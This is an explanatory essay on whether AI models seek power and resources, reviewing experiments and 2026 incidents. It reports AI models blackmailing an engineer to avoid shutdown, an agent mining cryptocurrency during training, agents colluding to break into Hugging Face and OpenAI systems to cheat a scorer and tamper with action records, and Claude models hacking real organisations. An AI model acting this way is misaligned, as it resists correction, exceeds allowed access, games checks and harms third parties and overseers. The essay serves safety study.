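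Hoscilowicz ended each scenario either by encouraging the model to put its objective first and keep control of the resources it needed, or by telling it to be open about what it was doing and to comply if people overrode it. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion or 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A "Base" model has learned only to continue text, an "Instruct" model has been trained further to follow instructions, and a "Thinking" model has been trained to reason at greater length. Hoscilowicz used GPT-5.2 to classify whether each answer proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour.

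| Model | Ending that encourages it | Ending that discourages it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, Base | 65.91% | 23.53% |
| 4 billion, Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% |
| 4 billion, Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% |
| 30 billion, Base | 60.00% | 25.35% |
| 30 billion, Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% |
| 30 billion, Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% |

For every model, changing the ending affected the score far more than switching to any other model with the same ending. Size had no consistent effect. With the encouraging ending, the larger Instruct model scored higher than the smaller one, but the larger Thinking model scored lower. Hoscilowicz stresses that the larger Instruct and Thinking models scored lower when the ending discouraged the behaviour, but for the Instruct models the gap of 1.41 points is a difference of only one scenario. The Thinking models were not consistently worse than the Instruct models either.

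Every scenario had either an encouraging or a discouraging ending, so these figures do not show what the models would do by default. The encouraging ending is close to an instruction to behave this way, so a score of 81.69 per cent may reflect obedience more than any drive for power. The discouraging ending also led the two larger Instruct and Thinking models to refuse about a fifth of the tasks, which accounts for some of their good scores. The models only wrote answers, whereas those in *Instrumental Choices* and *SysAdmin* could act on a computer.

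The experiment does show that the same model can be at either end of the scale. This helps a developer who wants a cautious system as much as it helps someone who wants the opposite. Hoscilowicz thinks the problem is worst for models that anyone can download, since their users can change the training as well as the prompt.

### Blackmail and the role-play objection

The experiments that drew the most attention come from Anthropic's 2025 case study of what it called agentic misalignment. Models from many developers faced fictional workplace dilemmas in which they had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In the best-known scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

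*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the same work, includes some of the models' written reasoning. One model wrote that its main goal was to serve American interests, that it could not do so once it was decommissioned, and that it therefore had to prevent that. The same reasoning applies to Russell's robot, which cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

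Many people objected that the scenarios were contrived. A model trained on a great deal of fiction might treat an incriminating email and an imminent shutdown as the opening of a thriller and continue the story. Anthropic did want vivid results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers.

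Kutasov and colleagues largely accept the explanation. They think Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of conversations and did not prepare it to act on its own with tools, so in the blackmail scenario it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in stories. To test this, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 other names in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. It misbehaved fairly often when the prompt called it Claude, but much more often under the other names.

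The usual reply is that a threatening email does much the same harm whatever the machine's reason for sending it, even if a model with access to a real email account is responding to a real situation as if it were a thriller. This is a good reason to worry about the behaviour, but it doesn't make the experiment evidence for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents will seek power because power serves their goals. A model that copies the villains in its training data might seek power even when power wouldn't serve its goals, and might stop if it had been trained on stories whose characters behave better.

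Researchers reported high rates of shutdown resistance in language models doing a simple maths exercise. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that a follow-up analysis found ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording could explain much of the resistance.

*Instrumental Choices* partly tried to address both objections, role-play and confusion, by using dull office work and written policies. Only 11 of its 1,680 transcripts contain a clear remark about being in a test, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Vague policies raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 14, but models also took forbidden shortcuts when the rules were clear and the setting was mundane. Role-play and confusion probably explain a good part, but not all, of the most alarming results from 2025.

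### Changing the training

Kutasov and colleagues tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave in scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Before this training, it misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs, averaged over the scenarios. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then wrote new examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much material of the same kind reduced it to about 1 per cent.

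A less similar set of examples achieved the same result with a twenty-eighth of the material. In these, a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to better fit Anthropic's "constitution", a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of runs.

After the advice training, the model's written reasoning in the blackmail scenario still listed blackmail as a way to stop its decommissioning, but rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and the model decided to comply. In Thorstad's terms, Goal Realization was true of the model, and its reasoning reflected this, but Goal Pursuit was false. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reaches a decision, but the model's actions also changed.

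A model's rate of blackmail also fell, from 65 to 19 per cent, when Kutasov and colleagues trained it on texts about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In further experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, similarly found that two models can go through identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they were trained on beforehand.

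None of this training was meant to make the models more or less capable, but it changed how often they did harm by a factor of about 20. General ability therefore does not determine how a model behaves when harm would be useful. The experiments concern blackmail and sabotage, so they are less direct evidence about whether models seek money or computing power, but the differences between models in *Instrumental Choices* fit the same conclusion.

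These results are consistent with a default tendency to seek resources, since Omohundro's drives are only defaults and Anthropic's training may have counteracted them. But the results also suggest that the default depends on what a model has learned from. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the cause, a model with too little safety training falls back on behaving like the AIs people have written about, most of which go wrong.

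It is harder to say how well such training generalizes. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence, because Anthropic trained it on scenarios much like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training, and its blackmail rate fell to near zero. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had a blackmail rate of zero without training on similar scenarios. The result for Opus 4.5 is better evidence, although models that came after the 2025 study may have learned about the test from the internet.

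Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, was less hopeful in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found that training on reasons generalises better than training on examples alone, but both kinds could still fall short in situations that nobody thought to test. They say that they cannot rule out scenarios in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

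### Testing more capable models

The models in these experiments are no longer the most capable. The newest in *Instrumental Choices* date from the first half of 2026, before GPT-6 and Claude Mythos 5.2, so their scores may not apply to later systems. *SysAdmin* allowed at most 25 turns per job and ten jobs in a row, while a system that works for weeks could gain control gradually. Azarm and colleagues suggest that their tasks may have been too short for instrumental convergence to appear.

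Better models are also harder to test. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, they are better at spotting artificial data and obstacles, so a setting that looked realistic to one generation may look fake to the next. In one OpenAI study, models that often thought about how they would be assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to the usual assumption that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remain useful for comparing models.

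A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges in *SysAdmin* relied partly on each model's stated thoughts to distinguish a mistake from an attempt to gain power. If a model wrote out less of its reasoning, they would have to rely more on its actions.

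The experiments also offered the models very little to gain, far less than the near-absolute power Tarsney has in mind. In the budget task, a model that broke the rules could gain 500 credits for its team's cloud services.

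## Behaviour recorded outside planned experiments

The case that looks most like an AI gathering resources for itself came up by accident, during the training of ROME, an agent from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that writes software and does other jobs on a computer. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report by the team that built it, ROME used some of the processors available to it to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that earn digital money. It hadn't been prompted to do this, and its tasks didn't require it.

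### Mining during training

The team learned of the agent's behaviour when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported violations coming from the training servers, including attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured server or an outside attacker. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with its records of the agent's activity. The traffic consistently occurred while the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions responsible. In another incident, the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

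The team called these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning in an agent that can use tools by itself. It concluded that such models were still far behind in safety and controllability. It also built new training examples in which an agent encounters a hidden security risk and responds safely.

"Instrumental" suggests that the mining served some goal, but the team doesn't identify one. Omohundro's chess robot would seek money to hire tutors. ROME, however, was rewarded for completing tasks, and the mining took computing power away from training. The team doesn't report any attempt to spend the proceeds or any reasoning about their use. Reinforcement learning leads a model to try many different actions, and a model trained on a vast amount of code has probably encountered mining programs, so ROME may have run one without any further plan. If mining had somehow increased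 its reward, the mining would probably have become more frequent as training went on. The team saw no clear pattern over time and gives no figures for how often the mining happened.

ROME took something valuable that was of no use for its task, which the models in *Instrumental Choices* almost never did. This makes the case more worrying than a forbidden budget transfer, but also a poor fit for instrumental convergence, which predicts that agents will take resources because the resources help them achieve their goals.

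### Break-ins during security tests

The incidents of 2026 fit the theory better, because the models involved were plainly trying to achieve something. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent in the test had to attack a practice program and retrieve a secret string of characters, known as a flag. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

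OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 took part in the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.) The agents gained control of Hugging Face servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

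They did this mainly to cheat. Most of them had already found the right flag by a forbidden route, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got it. They hoped that other people's test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how the scorer worked and how to fool it. The scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI attributed the behaviour to a habit of cheating that earlier training had rewarded, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. OpenAI had also run the test without many of the protections it uses for customers. In a later test, it found that restoring the usual ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

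Some agents read the messages and refused to join in, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90 per cent soon joined it.

Anthropic described four smaller incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Claude models had to retrieve a flag from a fictional organisation's computer. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them, and in seven runs they got into the systems of real organisations.

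In July Anthropic treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything they saw was part of a simulation. By September it thought the models had been too ready to believe this. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package and used it to get into a security company's database. When Anthropic reran parts of this case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unmistakable.

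Anthropic named two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, and defined recklessness as a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. An agent with a strong drive to keep operating probably wouldn't have tried to stop first.

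The OpenAI agents were less transparent. At least a fifth of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small trials. In every case the investigators saw, the agent aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not a person.

### Enough for the task, or as much as possible

Claude Mythos 5 once tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to get an email address. It failed, but then found a free email service and continued without the money. This is a very clear case of an instrumental goal, because the model sought money for a specific purpose and a free alternative served just as well.

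An agent bent on open-ended accumulation would instead keep gathering money after it had its email address, because more money might help with whatever came next. One way to distinguish this from gathering resources for a task is to ask what would make the agent stop. By that test, most of what the models did in 2026 was tied to their tasks. Activity around Hugging Face fell sharply after a couple of days, whereas an agent that valued control of the servers for its own sake would have had good reason to stay. The activity fell partly because many of the agents' runs had ended and partly because they had found nothing there that would help them fool the scorer.

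A finite task did not keep the damage small, however. The OpenAI agents behaved much like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Many had the correct flag for days but kept breaking into computers so that the flag would count. They did not appear to want an unlimited number of servers. But each new one seemed to offer a slightly better chance of success, and too little in their motives or surroundings discouraged them from taking it.

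Some agents also went beyond their own tasks. OpenAI reports that certain agents stopped considering only what would help them individually and began to collect access, login details and information that might be useful to the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Wijk and colleagues found agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the others. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents would gather things because they are broadly useful, with no particular use in mind. The collecting that OpenAI reports is the best evidence for their view in any of these incidents, though the group's purpose was still to pass a test.

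### How incidents come to light

After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but this may not be a reliable rate.

But in most of those runs the model had neither an opportunity nor a reason to break into anything. When Anthropic simulated the circumstances of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The rate therefore ranges from one in 69 million to about 80 per cent, depending on which runs one counts. Incident reports don't record how often a model had the chance to take something it shouldn't, so one can't work out from them how likely it is to do so when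 it has the chance. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that its first three cases were not a controlled comparison.

The number of cases that have gone unnoticed is also unknown. In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but it overlooked another set of runs with internet access. One of those runs contained a January break-in that nobody discovered until August. OpenAI staff saw agents leaving messages for one another in late May, but the people who led the response to a security problem in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. Alibaba's team learned about the mining because it happened to set off a firewall. Less conspicuous behaviour might not have been detected, and a developer that kept poor records, or preferred not to publish them, would appear to have had no incidents.

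Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack thoroughly, but left open the questions that matter most for predicting what a later system will do. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

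Predictions would be risky in any case, because models change quickly. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took the harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, far less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain the improvement, but it is cautious about the result because the models acted only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true in this case.

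### A rehearsal for takeover, or a limited risk

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the technique of training models on human feedback and now leads the Alignment Research Center, said in lectures in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he meant that AI systems with goals would decide what happens on Earth and no person could stop them. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which republished the lectures, says that in his view the Hugging Face incident followed "almost the same arc an AI takeover attempt would". By its account, the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

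In Thorstad's terms, the incident is good evidence of Goal Pursuit in one group of agents, but it lacked most of what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. Similarly, a teenager who breaks into his school at night to change his exam marks goes through the same doors as an arsonist. His success shows that the locks are bad, but it reveals little about whether he would burn the school down.

Christiano argues that the missing parts could appear because current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He says penalties for cheating sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly. People often prevent such a model from getting a high score, so a more capable one might well come to treat them as obstacles. This is the argument for instrumental convergence applied to a specific goal, getting a high score. It depends on how developers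 train models, and Christiano thinks better methods and a slower pace could reduce the danger.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and drew only on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

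The two assessments can be reconciled. Christiano is talking about the next few years and METR about models that existed in July, and neither takes much reassurance from the models' motives. If the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, it can be expected to stay low only while those limits remain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, suggests that they may not remain for very long. The review agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

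### If AGI is already here

Four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI has already arrived, according to a university article by Erika Johnson. If they are right, existing systems, and not just a hypothetical oracle, show that AGI can exist without seeking resources. People use these systems every day to correct their spelling or plan a holiday, and the systems do what they are asked and then stop.

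Systems that had an opportunity to take resources and left them alone are better counterexamples than a model correcting spelling, which has nothing to take. They include GPT-5.5, when it reported a budget shortfall instead of taking money from another team's account, and the agents that read about the attack on Hugging Face and declined to help. Any capable assistant would probably seek resources in some situation, since a user can ask it to raise money, so the claim that every AGI would do so in *some* situation is much less interesting.

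The counterexample also works only if present systems are AGI, which depends on the definition. They are perhaps most likely to qualify under the lower grades of *Levels of AGI*. GPT-5 fell far short of AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, so its good behaviour in ordinary use is not a counterexample under that definition. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, much of which is physical. Genewein and colleagues describe human-level AGI as still to come, perhaps within a decade and perhaps later.

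Other critics object to judging intelligence by performance at all. A February 2026 essay in Tech Policy Press, replying to the *Nature* article, suggests that intelligence might be an inner state that makes discernment possible, in which case a language model could pass every test and still not qualify as intelligent.

If present systems are not AGI, an assistant that corrects someone's spelling and then stops is not a counterexample to the claim that AGI by definition seeks resources. But ROME's mining and the attack on Hugging Face are then not cases of AGI seeking resources either. All three are only weak evidence of what AGI might do.
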